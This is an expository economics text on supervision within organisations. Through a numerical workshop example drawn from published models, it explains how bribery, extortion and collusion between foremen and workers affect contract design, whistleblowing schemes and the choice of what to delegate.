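The following numerical example uses a simplified version of Tirole's model. Everyone is risk-neutral, so they care only about their average pay, and the owner must always pay each person at least what the job costs him. Each unit of effort adds one unit to output, and an effort of e costs the worker e²/2. Clean timber adds 0.2 more to output than knotty timber. The two are equally likely, and the foreman finds proof half the time, so each of the four states occurs one day in four. The owner's payoffs below leave out the foreman's basic salary and average productivity, which she gets in any case.

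If the owner knew the timber's condition, she would always ask for an effort of 1, because up to that point another bit of effort is worth more than it costs. She would pay 0.5 for it and keep 0.5.

Without a foreman, she asks for an effort of e on knotty days and pays the worker his cost, e²/2. On clean days he could produce the same output with an effort of e − 0.2, which would gain him e²/2 − (e − 0.2)²/2, or 0.2e − 0.02. To get full effort from him on those days, she has to leave him this much as rent. Raising e slightly gains her 1 − e per unit on a knotty day and costs her 0.2 per unit in rent on a clean one. Knotty and clean days are equally common, so she raises e until 1 − e equals 0.2, at an effort of 0.8. She then keeps 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48 on knotty days and, after rent of 0.14, 0.36 on clean days, for an average of 0.42.

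An honest foreman improves on this on the half of days when he finds proof. Whether the proof shows clean or knotty timber, she can then ask for full effort at cost and keep 0.5. On the other days, clean and knotty timber are still equally likely, so she uses the old contract and averages 0.42. Her overall average is 0.46, so the foreman is worth hiring at any salary up to 0.04.

Suppose she offers the same contract to a foreman who takes bribes. He hides every proof of clean timber, and on those days she pays the worker his 0.14 rent and keeps 0.36 instead of 0.5. Her average falls to 0.425, which is still slightly above the 0.42 she would make alone, because the foreman still brings her proof of knotty timber. But if she had hired him for a salary of 0.02, expecting to clear 0.44, she would be left with 0.405, less than she would make without him.

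To stop the bribes, she can reward the foreman for proof of clean timber. The reward has to be at least 0.14, since hiding the proof is worth that much to the worker. This makes the foreman honest, but she still averages 0.425, because on days with proof of clean timber she saves 0.14 on the worker and spends it on the foreman.

She gains only when she also changes the worker's contract. The rent on clean days depends on how much effort she asks for on knotty days without proof, and the foreman's reward has to match that rent. Each extra unit of effort on those knotty days now adds 0.2 to the rent when the timber is clean without proof and 0.2 to the reward when it is clean with proof. She therefore sets effort where 1 − e = 0.4, so e = 0.6. The rent and the reward both fall to 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.02 = 0.10. She keeps 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.42 on knotty days without proof, 0.5 on knotty days with it, and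 0.4 on every clean day. The average is 0.43, the best she can do with a contract that leaves no room for bribes.

| State | No foreman | Honest foreman | Bribery ignored | Best bribe-proof contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knotty, with proof | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Knotty, no proof | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Clean, no proof | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Clean, with proof | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
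| Average payoff | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.425 | 0.43 |
| Effort when knotty, no proof | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Reward for proof of clean timber | none | none | none | 0.10 |

The possibility of bribery reduces the highest salary she could afford to pay the foreman from 0.04 to 0.01, even though he never takes a bribe under the best contract. An outsider looking for corruption in this workshop would find only a foreman who receives a bonus and a worker who is idle whenever the timber is bad and nobody can prove it.

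### Rewarding proof and weakening incentives

In the example, the owner should pay the supervisor at least as much for incriminating evidence as the worker would pay him to hide it. She should also weaken the worker's incentives so that he gains less from hiding evidence. Mookherjee names the same two remedies in the full model, and notes that the first gives the supervisor a rent and the second lowers the worker's effort.

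The second remedy is harsh on a worker who has knotty timber but no proof of it. He doesn't lose money in the example, but the owner gives him less to do than would be worthwhile. The problem gets worse when the foreman is better at finding proof. If the foreman found it three days in four, the same calculation would put effort on unproved knotty days at only 0.2. Most genuine excuses would then come with proof, so an excuse without it would look suspicious, and the owner would lose little by discouraging it. The reward would fall to 0.02 and the owner's average would rise to 0.45, compared with 0.48 with an honest foreman who was equally good at finding proof.

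In Tirole's model, she could not save money by letting the bribes happen and allowing for them in the contract. His equivalence principle is that for any contract under which the supervisor and the worker collude, there is another under which they don't and everyone ends up with the same amount.

The argument resembles the one for the revelation principle. Suppose the owner ignores bribery, and on days with proof of clean timber the worker pays the foreman 0.05 out of his 0.14. The owner could instead promise to pay the foreman 0.05 and let the worker keep 0.09 whenever the foreman hands over such proof. All three would get what they got before, and the two men would gain nothing by hiding the proof, since they would still have only 0.14 between them. The owner can therefore consider only bribe-proof contracts without missing a better one.

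The principle depends on every supervisor being willing to take a bribe. Suppose some foremen would never take one, and the owner cannot tell which. A reward of 0.10 for proof of clean timber also goes to the honest foremen, who would have handed over the proof without it. If she offers no reward and keeps the worker's effort at 0.6 on unproved knotty days, the dishonest foremen cost her exactly as much as before, and the honest ones save her 0.10 each time they find such proof. In a richer model from 1996, which Açıkgöz summarises, Kofman and Lawarrée found that the better policy depends on the mix of honest and dishonest supervisors, because preventing collusion wastes rewards on the honest ones, while allowing it lets the dishonest ones take advantage.

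Bribes that lose value when they change hands have the opposite effect. If the foreman can spend only 0.08 of a 0.10 bribe without attracting attention, a reward of 0.08 is enough to keep him honest, while tolerating the bribe still costs the owner 0.10. Tirole assumed that bribes lose no value, so an owner who makes secret payments difficult should be able to do better than Tirole's model implies.

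### How much risk the supervisor can take

A reward for proof makes the foreman's income depend on luck, since he collects it only if the timber is clean and the slip turns up. The cost of keeping him honest therefore depends on how he feels about risk.

At one extreme, the foreman is risk-neutral and will accept a lower salary for the chance of a reward. The owner can then leave the worker's effort at 0.8 and offer the foreman 0.14 for proof of clean timber. He collects it one day in four, or 0.035 a day on average, so she can cut his basic salary by 0.035. That raises her payoff from 0.425 to 0.46, the most she could get with an honest foreman. Her payoff was lower in the worked example only because she was not allowed to cut his salary.

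Mookherjee describes a more drastic way to get the same result, which is to sell the firm to the supervisor. The foreman would pay the owner a fixed sum each day and keep whatever the workshop made. He would then have no one to mislead, and the three-level hierarchy would become an ordinary relationship between employer and worker. But at a price that gave the owner her 0.46, he would earn 0.06 less than his usual salary on knotty days with proof and 0.08 less on knotty days without it. On clean days he would earn exactly his usual salary without proof and 0.14 more with it, which would exactly cover the two shortfalls. Few foremen have the savings for this, and those who do may prefer to own a workshop outright.

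At the other extreme, a supervisor with infinite risk aversion judges a job only by its worst possible outcome. He places no value in advance on the chance of a reward, so he accepts no cut in salary for it. This takes the owner back to 0.43. She gains over having no foreman only from his work as an advocate, because catching the worker in clean timber saves her nothing after she has paid for the proof. Mookherjee describes the firm at this extreme as unproductive and unprofitable, but notes that the supervisor is still worth hiring if he would work for very little.

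Most supervisors are presumably somewhere in between. The owner can offer them some reward in place of salary, but has to add a premium for the risk. The more they dislike risk, the more she should rely on weakening the worker's incentives instead.

### Collusion without money

Foremen do not often take cash from the people they supervise. For convenience, Tirole treated the hidden transfers as money, but he expected most real ones to take other forms. He drew his evidence from sociologists who had studied workplaces up close.

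One of them was Melville Dalton, who studied managers in American factories and businesses ethnographically and gave a chapter of his book to the way official and unofficial rewards interlock. Tirole's cases from this literature include exchanges of favours, inspections that people were warned about in advance, and accidents that nobody recorded. A warning is an easy favour for an inspector to do, and it can save a department head a great deal of embarrassment. It also defeats the inspection, because the random visits in Calvo and Wellisz's model worked only as long as nobody knew when to expect one. As with the lost grading slip, a supervisor who leaves an accident unrecorded doesn't have to invent anything, and the head office receives a report with nothing in it.

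The other main source was the French sociologist Michel Crozier, whose *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (2010), first published in 1963, covers a clerical agency in Paris and the state tobacco monopoly. Tirole reports that Crozier found superiors had great difficulty getting information about the shops from their foremen, who mostly sided with the employees. The technical engineer in the tobacco factories likewise protected the privileges of his maintenance workers. Crozier concluded that someone in that position could not be expected to give trustworthy information.

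These studies are good evidence that supervisors shield the people below them, but they don't measure how much the shielding harms the organization or test whether a reward for disclosure would have ended it. Some of it may not be harmful. Crozier thought that in many cases common sense, and even the general interest, led the supervisor to falsify his information so that the group could reach an acceptable result. Such cases don't arise in Tirole's model because the owner's contract already accounts for every possible state. Real rules don't cover every situation, so a foreman who bends them may be helping the owner.

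Favours also make the first design rule harder to apply. If the worker can offer only money, the owner can work out the largest possible bribe, because the worker would not pay more than his rent. She cannot easily put a monetary value on a long friendship, or on the cooperation a foreman will need from his workers the next time an order is late. A bonus for turning in a colleague may have to be very large to outweigh these things, and once a foreman has collected it, his workers may stop telling him anything.

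Tirole drew other remedies from his theory. Long relationships help people keep promises made in secret, so an organisation may want to shorten them. He suggested this as a reason for using consulting firms and for moving civil servants from post to post. Organisations should also limit strong incentives, because these give people something to hide. And because supervisors' reports are unreliable, organisations should tend to run on impersonal rules and give supervisors less discretion than their knowledge would justify. Tirole thought all of this fitted casual observation and counted that as indirect evidence, but it is rather weak evidence because rigid rules and flat pay have many other explanations.

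Tirole was similarly cautious about American defence contracts. According to a 1962 study by Peck and Scherer, the government seldom let its contractors choose freely how to deal with subcontractors. One would expect this if the government feared private deals between the two, but Tirole pointed out that it might only have wanted the contractors to supervise more carefully.

### Paying the supervisor not to look

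In all the cases so far, the foreman takes the bribe after he has found something. A worker might instead pay him beforehand not to inspect the work. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility and a cost of supervision to Tirole's model. They call this ex ante collusion, and they use ex post collusion for cases where the worker and foreman misrepresent what the foreman has found.

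Suppose the foreman would give up 0.01 to avoid the effort of looking for the slip, and the owner offers him the bribe-proof reward of 0.10. The worker sees that the timber is clean. If the foreman looks, there is an even chance that he finds the slip and the worker loses a rent of 0.10, so the worker would pay up to 0.05 to prevent the search. If the foreman doesn't look, he gives up an even chance of the 0.10 reward, which is also worth 0.05, but he avoids the effort. Together they are therefore 0.01 better off if he doesn't look. A reward just large enough to make him hand over a slip he already has is too small to make him search for one.

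The owner can prevent the deal by raising the reward to 0.12. The search is then worth 0.06 to the foreman, or 0.05 after subtracting the cost of his effort, and the worker cannot offer more than that. In general, she has to add to the reward the cost of looking divided by the chance of finding proof. Similarly, in Bac and Kucuksenel's model, the principal prevents ex ante collusion by widening the gap between the supervisor's pay for an empty report and his pay for one that contains evidence of productivity.

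They also found that she can ignore these deals when supervision takes little effort and is likely to produce information, and that she then doesn't have to worry separately about whether the supervisor will look. A plausible reason is that the foreman's search can help the worker too. If they have to make their deal before they know the state of the timber, a promise not to look gives up any chance of proving that it is knotty. When looking takes almost no effort, that loss could outweigh the effort saved. With other numbers, according to the 2005 version of the paper, the principal can ignore ex post collusion instead. The example suggests why, since a reward of 0.12 is more than enough to stop the foreman from hiding a slip he has found.

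When the supervisor looks for hidden action (here, the worker's effort) instead of hidden information, collusion may cost the principal nothing extra. Kessler (2000) proved this in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* for reports that are hard evidence. In the workshop, this could happen if the owner promised the foreman a large bonus for proof that the worker was idle. The worker couldn't afford a larger bribe, so he would work, and the owner would never have to pay the bonus. By contrast, she regularly has to pay the reward for reporting clean timber, because the timber is clean half the time whatever anyone does.

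However, a bonus that the foreman never collects gives him little reason to inspect. In a master's thesis that Bac supervised, Açıkgöz made both the worker's effort and the supervisor's inspection costly, and let the two men make a deal before either had started. He gives the example of a police officer and his superior who agree in advance to share the Mafia's money and ignore what it does. Unlike in the hidden-information model, the owner can't safely ignore either kind of collusion, because preventing one doesn't necessarily prevent the other. Guarding against deals made in advance raises her expected costs, and in some cases doubles them. But a contract that makes it unprofitable to pay the supervisor not to inspect also gives him enough reason to inspect.

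Açıkgöz then compared a supervisor who checks effort with one who checks output, assuming that both have the same inspection costs and the same chance of finding hard evidence. Checking effort was cheaper. Output depends partly on luck, so proof of poor output is only indirect evidence against the worker. When the supervisor checks output, the owner also cannot keep reducing everyone's pay as inspection gets cheaper, because below a certain level someone would again gain by paying to have the evidence hidden.

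## Designing reports when evidence is weak

A foreman can hide the timber merchant's grading slip but cannot forge it, which limits how he can lie. Much of what a supervisor knows, though, has no such document to support it. If he thinks the timber looked poor or that somebody has been slacking, the owner has only his word for it.

In the simplest version of the workshop, ten crates take $60 worth of effort in clean timber and $100 worth in knotty. If the foreman and the worker both know which timber they have and can promise each other any secret payment, they will send the report that leaves them the most in total, as the production engineer and his worker did. They act as one person who both judges the timber and nails the crates, so the owner still has to pay a rent on clean days, and the foreman only affects who gets it.

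### A foreman who is not quite sure

In *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003) found a solution for cases where the supervisor knows less than the worker. In their model, the worker knows his own costs exactly, while the supervisor has only an indication of them, which the worker also sees. The supervisor has to propose any secret deal before he learns the exact costs.

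Suppose the foreman sees only the outside of the timber stack. When it looks good, the timber is clean three times in four. The owner also asks the worker, and she can reduce his rent on clean days by ordering fewer crates whenever he says the timber is knotty. This is most worthwhile when the timber is probably clean, so she orders eight crates on a claim of knotty timber if the foreman says the stack looked good, and ten if he says it looked bad. A worker with clean timber earns a rent of $32 in the first case and $40 in the second, so he would pay the foreman up to $8 to call a good-looking stack bad.

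The owner can respond with a fine and a bonus that matches the bribe. When the foreman says that the stack looked good, she pays him $8 if the worker then admits that the timber is clean, and fines him $24 if the worker says it is knotty. Clean timber is three times as likely as knotty timber, so the bonus and the fine cancel out on average.

Under the fine, the two men could also gain from a different lie. If the stack looks good but the timber is knotty, they could save $24 by saying that the stack looked bad. But the foreman doesn't yet know whether the timber is knotty. If he promises to say "bad" whenever the worker claims knotty timber, a worker with clean timber will make the same claim, because it is now worth $40 to him instead of $32. The foreman would have to pay him the other $8 to tell the truth. He would pay $8 three times in four to save $24 one time in four, and gain nothing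 on average. A slightly larger reward for honesty is enough to prevent the lie, and the owner does practically as well as if she had seen the stack herself.

This works perfectly only for a foreman who doesn't mind risk. Others will want extra pay for a job that might cost them $24 on a bad day, so the owner should bring the two orders closer together, which shrinks both the bonus and the fine. The scheme also fails if the foreman knows too much. A foreman who could recognise knotty timber at a glance would make his deal only on knotty days and never pay the fine. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues conclude that a supervisor's information is worthless to the principal when it is perfect or empty, and most valuable somewhere in between. An owner using this scheme should probably worry if her foreman hardly ever reported a good-looking stack.

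They also proved that she would lose nothing by contracting only with the foreman and letting him contract with the worker. If she dealt with the worker directly, she could offer him more if he refused the foreman's secret deal, but that would only make such deals work more smoothly.

### Threats against honest workers

A supervisor who can invent reports can extort a worker by threatening to file a false bad report unless the worker pays him. Extortion does more damage than bribery because it harms workers who have done their job.

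Suppose a worker gets $20 if the foreman reports that he worked and nothing if the foreman reports that he idled, and a day's effort costs the worker $4. If the foreman takes a $10 bribe to cover for an idle worker, the worker nets $10 by idling and $16 by working, so he works. If the foreman also takes $10 from hard workers by threatening to report them as idle, the worker nets only $6 by working, so he idles.

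A bonus for reporting idleness is a good defence against bribery when the foreman needs proof, but without that requirement it also gives him a reason to accuse innocent workers. Che, Huang and Zhang (2021), in *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy*, summarise a 2010 model by Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun in which the principal does better by allowing some bribery because this reduces the scope for extortion.

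### Hiring the foreman before the work starts

In *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, Angelucci and Russo (2012) model a nearly worst-case supervisor, who can invent any report and will carry out a threat even when he gains nothing by it. They found that he is useful only if the principal appoints him before the worker chooses how hard to work.

Suppose effort costs the worker $10, and an order succeeds three times in four if he works and one time in four if he idles. Without a foreman, the owner has to pay him $20 for each success, or an average of $15 per order. A foreman would find out half the time whether the worker had worked. By the formulas in the paper, if half of every secret payment is lost on the way, the owner should pay nobody when the order fails. When it succeeds, she should pay the foreman $2 whatever he reports, and the worker $16, or $8 if the foreman reports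 that he idled.

If the foreman arrives after the work is done, he can threaten hard workers and idle ones alike, and take $8 of the $16 from each. The worker then keeps $8 for a success, or $6 on average if he works, which doesn't cover his effort. He idles, and the foreman's report doesn't depend on what he did.

A foreman who arrives beforehand, by contrast, wants the worker to work, because he gets his $2 only if the order succeeds. He promises to leave a hard worker alone and to take everything from one he catches idling. Working is now worth $2 to the worker after his effort. Idling is also worth $2, because an idle worker gets his $16 only if the order succeeds anyway and the foreman has not caught him. A penny more is enough to make him choose to work. The foreman's $2 is likewise just enough to keep him from letting the worker idle and sharing the pay when the order succeeds by luck.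 The owner spends $13.50 on average, a saving of $1.50.

The owner saves money only because some of the money in secret payments is lost. If none were lost, the foreman would need $4 to stay interested in success, and the owner's bill would be $15 again. The scheme also depends on the foreman keeping a promise that no court would enforce. If workers on successful orders said he was still taking part of their pay, the scheme would have failed.

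Angelucci and Russo point out that their result goes against the usual advice, also given by Tirole, to keep supervisors' appointments short. Short appointments make it harder for a supervisor and an agent to trust each other to honor a bribe, but also to honor a promise of fair treatment. With hard evidence, the date of appointment makes no difference in their model.

### When the foreman is honestly mistaken

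A foreman may also accuse someone by mistake. Che and colleagues studied this in a case with two workers and a supervisor who sometimes knows who worked and sometimes only thinks he knows. The supervisor cannot alter a report without the help of a worker who benefits, which rules out extortion.

Suppose effort costs each worker $10. If both work, they always fill the day's order, and if one idles, they fill it one day in five. On 60% of days, the foreman knows who worked. On the rest, he forms one of four impressions at random: that both worked, that both idled, that only the first worked, or that only the second worked. The owner pays nothing if the order is not filled.

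On one in ten of the days when both men work, the foreman will wrongly believe that only the first worker idled. To prevent all bribes, the owner has to pay the foreman as much for the accusation as the worker would have earned, $13.16 in this example. The innocent worker gets nothing. She could instead pay the foreman nothing for accusations and set the wage at $12.20. The accused worker then offers the foreman a share of his wage to change the report. If they split it equally, the worker keeps $6.10, which is unfair but better than nothing.

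An idle worker can buy the same favour. In this example he would get the chance on 14% of days, compared with 10% for a hard worker, so the bribes on their own slightly encourage idleness. The owner tolerates them so that she can correct another mistake, which occurs when the foreman wrongly believes that both workers idled. Her contract gives each worker a reason to work as long as the other does, so when the foreman accuses both, she can conclude that he is wrong and pay both workers in full. This works only if she stops paying the foreman for accusing a single worker. Otherwise he would agree with one of the two to clear that worker's name and accuse only the other.

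The table shows the owner's total daily bill for different levels of accuracy.

| Days when the foreman knows who worked | Ignore his reports | Prevent all bribes | Tolerate some bribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $25.00 | $31.25 | $25.64 |
| 60% | $25.00 | $26.32 | $24.39 |
| 90% | $25.00 | $21.28 | $22.73 |

Tolerance is the cheapest policy when the foreman knows the truth on 50% to 75% of days. Even then it saves little, and the owner would gain far more from a foreman who made fewer mistakes. The saving disappears if there is only one worker, because no accusation against him is obviously false. It also disappears if an uncertain foreman sees nothing instead of seeing the wrong thing.

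### Hiding what a bribe would cost

The owner can also deliberately keep workers from knowing how large a bribe they need to offer. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, suggest doing this by varying supervisors' incentives at random.

Suppose a worker can steal $40 worth of timber and would lose $100 if the foreman reported him. If the foreman covers for him, the owner finds out one time in five, perhaps through a back-check (a second, independent measurement), and dismisses the foreman. Dismissal hurts the foreman only if he earns more than he could elsewhere. If every foreman gets the same premium over outside pay, it has to be $200. Covering for the worker then carries an expected loss of $40, so the foreman would need a bribe of at least $40, which is everything the worker stole.

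Suppose the owner pays the $200 premium to 40% of foremen, chosen at random, and nothing extra to the others. A thief can offer $40, which any foreman will take, or he can offer a few cents, which 60% will take, and face a 40% chance of losing $100. Either way, he makes no profit on average. The average premium falls from $200 to $80, and with a full range of premiums it could fall to about $47.

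The owner must stick to the lottery, and foremen must be unable to prove their pay to a worker. Varying how closely she watches each foreman would have the same effect, but it would cause less resentment than unequal pay and leave the foreman no contract to show. Ortner and Chassang compare the idea to Operation Ampscam, in which New York police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them.

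However, random incentives can backfire because foremen already differ in their scruples, which workers can't see either. Random premiums help if most foremen have few scruples. But if most have strong ones, cutting the premium for some foremen makes them cheap to bribe, and the worker gains more from them than he loses from the better-paid ones.

The owner can judge the scheme by comparing foremen whose premiums already differ. Counting reports of theft before and after wouldn't work, since a rise could mean more theft or fewer successful bribes. Suppose nearly all foremen get $100 and report theft 6% of the time, while a few get nothing and report it 2% of the time, and a few get $200 and report it 12% of the time. The two extremes average 7%, more than the 6% for foremen who get $100. Workers' current bribes would therefore fail more often if premiums varied more, so varying them slightly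 more should reduce theft. If the best-paid foremen reported theft only 8% of the time, the average would be 5% and she should make premiums more equal. The test is valid only for small changes, and only if assigning premiums by lottery doesn't make foremen resentful and so more willing to take bribes.

Stapenhurst and Clausen (2026) note in *Turning Bribes into Lemons* that random pay deters wrongdoing only if monitoring is perfect. If monitoring sometimes produces evidence against people who behaved well, someone facing a report will always offer at least a small bribe, and some supervisors will take it.

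In their alternative, for hard evidence, the principal gives the supervisor and the worker a secret random number each. If the supervisor hands over the evidence, whoever has the higher number wins a prize slightly larger than the total gain from hiding it, but only if the gap between the numbers is large enough. Half the time the gap is too small and nobody wins.

Suppose the two consider hiding the evidence and splitting the gain equally. Anyone with the highest possible number wins half the time and expects slightly more from the prize than from the split, so he refuses. Someone with a slightly lower number then knows that anybody still willing to deal has a number no better than his, so he refuses too. The same reasoning applies down to the lowest numbers, so they never agree to a deal. In one example, a developer would make £10 million from a hotel that an auditor could block. Rewarding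 the auditor for evidence would cost £10.1 million each time, while the game costs £5.05 million on average.

Stapenhurst and Clausen prove that essentially nothing cheaper can block every possible deal, provided that the required margin is itself random. But both players have to look at their numbers and be unable to prove them to each other or give up their prizes in advance, which is hard to ensure in a workshop. The cost falls as more people take part. With n players, including the one who would pay the bribe, it is 1/n of the plain reward, so a second auditor with the same evidence would cut it from a half to a third.

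### Hiding who complained

Sometimes the foreman misbehaves and the worker could report him. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, analysed what happens when the foreman can threaten to retaliate. If the owner investigates after every complaint and at no other time, the foreman can infer from each investigation that somebody complained, and in a small workshop he will know who.

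Suppose a foreman threatens to do $50 worth of harm to a worker whenever the owner investigates. If the owner investigates every complaint and never investigates without one, complaining costs the worker the full $50. If the owner instead investigates 60% of the time after a complaint and 20% of the time without one, complaining raises the risk of retaliation by only 40 percentage points, so its expected cost is $20. The foreman would also have to punish some workers who had kept quiet, which makes his threat less useful. The drawback is that the owner ignores some genuine complaints and investigates some innocent foremen. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a principal who responds too strongly to complaints will stop receiving them.

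Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested a related idea at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. They surveyed workers by phone about harassment, and for some of them automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints. A worker whose record showed a complaint could plausibly deny making one. The researchers know the share, so they can subtract it from the totals. According to a summary on the economics site VoxDev, the survey covered 2,245 workers and asked about their direct supervisors.

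Under direct questioning, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threatening behaviour. With the random complaints, those rates rose by 290%, 271% and 45%, to roughly 6%, 7% and 14%. The increases are good evidence that fear had kept many workers quiet, although deniability may also make it safer to complain falsely. González-Torres, Boudreau and colleagues later reported that, in the same experiment, building rapport with workers and leaving out the names of their teams did not increase reporting.

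The method works only if workers understand it and believe that the company will add the random complaints. It has failed if reporting, minus the random share, doesn't rise, or if workers who complained still suffer more than those whose complaints the company added at random.

Pei and Strulovici (2019) argue in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* that severe penalties can also make complaints less informative. When a foreman has much more to lose from a conviction than to gain from abuse, having abused one worker makes him less inclined to abuse another. Each worker is also more willing to complain if he expects others to do so. An abused worker therefore has reason to think that his colleagues have not been abused and that he would be complaining alone. Complaints then depend more on what workers expect of one another than on what the foreman did. One remedy that Pei and Strulovici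 propose is a lighter punishment.

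## Choosing which decisions to delegate

So far the foreman has only reported to the owner, who sets the worker's pay and the day's output herself. She could instead make him a manager who agrees terms with the worker on her behalf, or let the worker decide how much to produce. Either way, the person deciding knows more than she does but wants a different outcome.

### Letting the worker decide

With one worker and no foreman, the owner loses nothing by letting the worker choose how many crates to make. In the earlier example, she paid $92 for ten crates when he reported clean timber and $80 for eight when he reported knotty timber. She could instead offer him both prices and let him pick. On a clean day, either number of crates leaves him $32 ahead, so an extra cent for ten is enough to make him choose ten. On a knotty day, ten crates would leave him $8 out of pocket, so he makes eight.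 He reports nothing, and she gets the same crates for the same money, apart from the extra cent. Mookherjee gives the general rule, known as the taxation principle, that the owner can replace any scheme of reports and orders for a single worker with a price list.

The price list works better than orders if the owner has trouble keeping her promises. Suppose a crate is worth $12 to her. If the worker says the timber is knotty and she believes him, she will want two more crates, because they are worth $24 to her and he will make them for $20. But if he expects that offer, he will report knotty timber on clean days too, since ten crates for $100 leave him $40 ahead. With the price list, he chooses the number himself, and by the time he hands over eight crates in the evening, it is too late for her to change the order.

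Paul Beaudry and Michel Poitevin made this argument for delegation in 1995. Poitevin also pointed out that the argument is limited because the owner may learn something during the day too. For example, if a customer cancels at noon, a worker who decides alone will keep nailing.

### A manager who sets the worker's price

Suppose the principal has one job to offer, worth 1 to her. The worker's cost of doing it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only he knows it. He accepts any offer that covers his cost, so he accepts an offer of p with probability p, and she earns p(1 − p) on average. Her best offer is 0.5, which he accepts half the time, so she earns 0.25 on average.

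Suppose the principal goes through a manager instead. He knows no more about the cost than she does, and he has no money to pay her in advance. She promises him q if the worker does the job. He offers the worker p and keeps the difference, so he earns p(q − p) on average and does best by offering half of q. The worker then accepts with probability q/2, and the principal earns (q/2)(1 − q) on average. She does best by promising the manager 0.5. He then offers the worker 0.25, the worker accepts one time in four, and she earns an average of 0.125, half of what she earned without him.

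The manager gains much less than the others lose. He earns 0.0625 on average, while the worker's average gain falls from 0.125 to about 0.03. Even when the principal deals directly with the worker, she turns away some worthwhile jobs, because a higher offer would also mean paying more to workers who would have accepted less. The manager faces the same trade-off, so he turns away more jobs. Economists call this double marginalisation, and it also occurs when two firms in a supply chain each add a markup.

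Each additional manager halves her profit, to 0.0625 with two and about 0.03 with three. Williamson had to assume a loss at each level, but here the loss comes from the managers' incentives. Mookherjee reports that McAfee and McMillan used rents that build up in this way to explain why large organisations become inefficient. Their 1995 model requires that no manager ever loses money.

The loss disappears if the manager can buy the right to the job for 0.25 before he approaches the worker, and the principal then pays him the full value of 1 if the worker does the job. The manager now faces the same choice the principal faced when she dealt with the worker herself, so he offers the worker 0.5. He expects to earn 0.25, which just covers the price he paid. The principal gets 0.25 whether or not the worker accepts. The manager loses 0.25 if the worker refuses and gains 0.25 if the worker accepts,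 so he needs savings and must not mind risk.

A principal usually hires a manager because he knows more than she does. The table shows her average profit, before any salary, for different levels of knowledge. In the last column, the manager buys the job before he learns anything.

| What the supervisor or manager knows about the worker's cost | He reports honestly, she sets the price | He sets the price, no advance payment | He buys the job in advance |
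|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Whether it is above or below 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| The exact cost | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A manager who knows the worker's exact cost pays exactly that, so the worker earns no rent, but the manager keeps the saving. To the principal, the manager looks like a single worker whose cost is somewhere between 0 and 1, so she does no better than if she had dealt with the worker herself. If the manager cannot pay in advance, the principal should prefer that he report the cost and let her set the price, as long as she can trust his reports.

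### When delegation costs nothing

Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995), in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, studied a harder case, in which the manager does part of the work and knows his own cost when he negotiates with the principal, who does not. The principal can no longer just sell him the job, because a price low enough for a manager with high costs would leave one with low costs a large profit.

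Melumad and colleagues proved that a principal can leave the worker's contract to a manager and do as well as if she contracted with both directly, provided three conditions hold. First, the manager must sign his contract with her and report his own cost before he talks to the worker. Otherwise he would know both costs when he negotiated with her and could earn a rent on both. Second, he must be indifferent to risk and able to bear a loss when costs turn out high. Third, she must see the revenue and either what he pays the worker or how much of the work he does himself. If these conditions fail, delegation generally does worse than direct contracting.

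When she can see what he pays the worker, she can pay the manager

β + γ(B − t),

where B is the revenue, t is his payment to the worker, and β is a salary that depends on the cost he reported. The share γ is 1/(1 + F/(θf)). Here θ is his own cost per unit, F is the probability that a manager's cost is that low or lower, and f is the probability density at that cost. If his cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to some limit, γ is exactly one half.

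Suppose the foreman can nail a crate himself for $3 worth of effort or pay the worker $5 to do it. If he kept all the profit, he would do it himself. If he keeps half, the worker's $5 costs him only $2.50, so he passes the crate on. The owner wants him to, even though this looks wasteful. If she let a foreman with a cost of $3 make more crates, she would have to leave more rent to foremen with lower costs, who could pretend that theirs was $3 too. With that rent included, the foreman's crate costs her $6, which is more than the worker's $5.

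Many firms run divisions as profit centres and pay each division's head a share of its profit. The formula suggests why that share should be less than 100%. It also shows that headquarters can use the division's total cost without inspecting its agreement with each worker.

Without that total, the manager tends to do too much himself and give the worker too little. If the two tasks have to match, as when one makes boxes and the other lids, the manager cannot shift work but will want to produce too much of everything, because his rent is income to him and a cost to the owner. Mookherjee suggests that this may be why managers like to build empires. In a 1992 model by Baron and Besanko, the owner solves the problem by deciding the quantity herself and delegating only the contract with the worker.

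Few managers meet these conditions. They dislike risk and have limited savings, and most have talked to their subordinates long before anyone negotiates a bonus. Mookherjee thinks the result applies, if at all, to defence procurement or health-care contracting, where the government deals with large corporations that can absorb a loss.

### What collusion changes

A foreman who keeps half the profit also has a reason to pad the wage bill. If he pays the worker an extra $10 and secretly gets $7 back, the $10 reduces his own pay by only $5. He is $2 ahead, the worker is $3 ahead, and the owner has lost $5.

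Direct contracts are also vulnerable to collusion, since workers who bid against each other can agree to bid high. Whether delegation makes collusion worse depends on small details of the models. In the model by Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, the owner lost nothing by contracting only with the foreman. Gorkem Celik changed what the foreman knows and allowed three levels of cost instead of two, and delegation then did strictly worse. The likely reason is that delegation weakens the worker's bargaining power by removing the contract he could fall back on if he refused the foreman's deal.

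Alberto Motta went further in 2009 by letting the worker admit the facts himself and work without a supervisor. With this kind of amnesty, a principal who contracts directly with the worker and the supervisor can overcome collusion completely in both models, provided that the two cannot coordinate on whether to sign up. Baliga and Sjöström analysed hidden action in *Decentralization and Collusion* (1998), where the agents work in sequence, share information and cannot be made to pay for losses. Mookherjee reports that delegating to one agent did as well as contracting with both in many circumstances, but not all.

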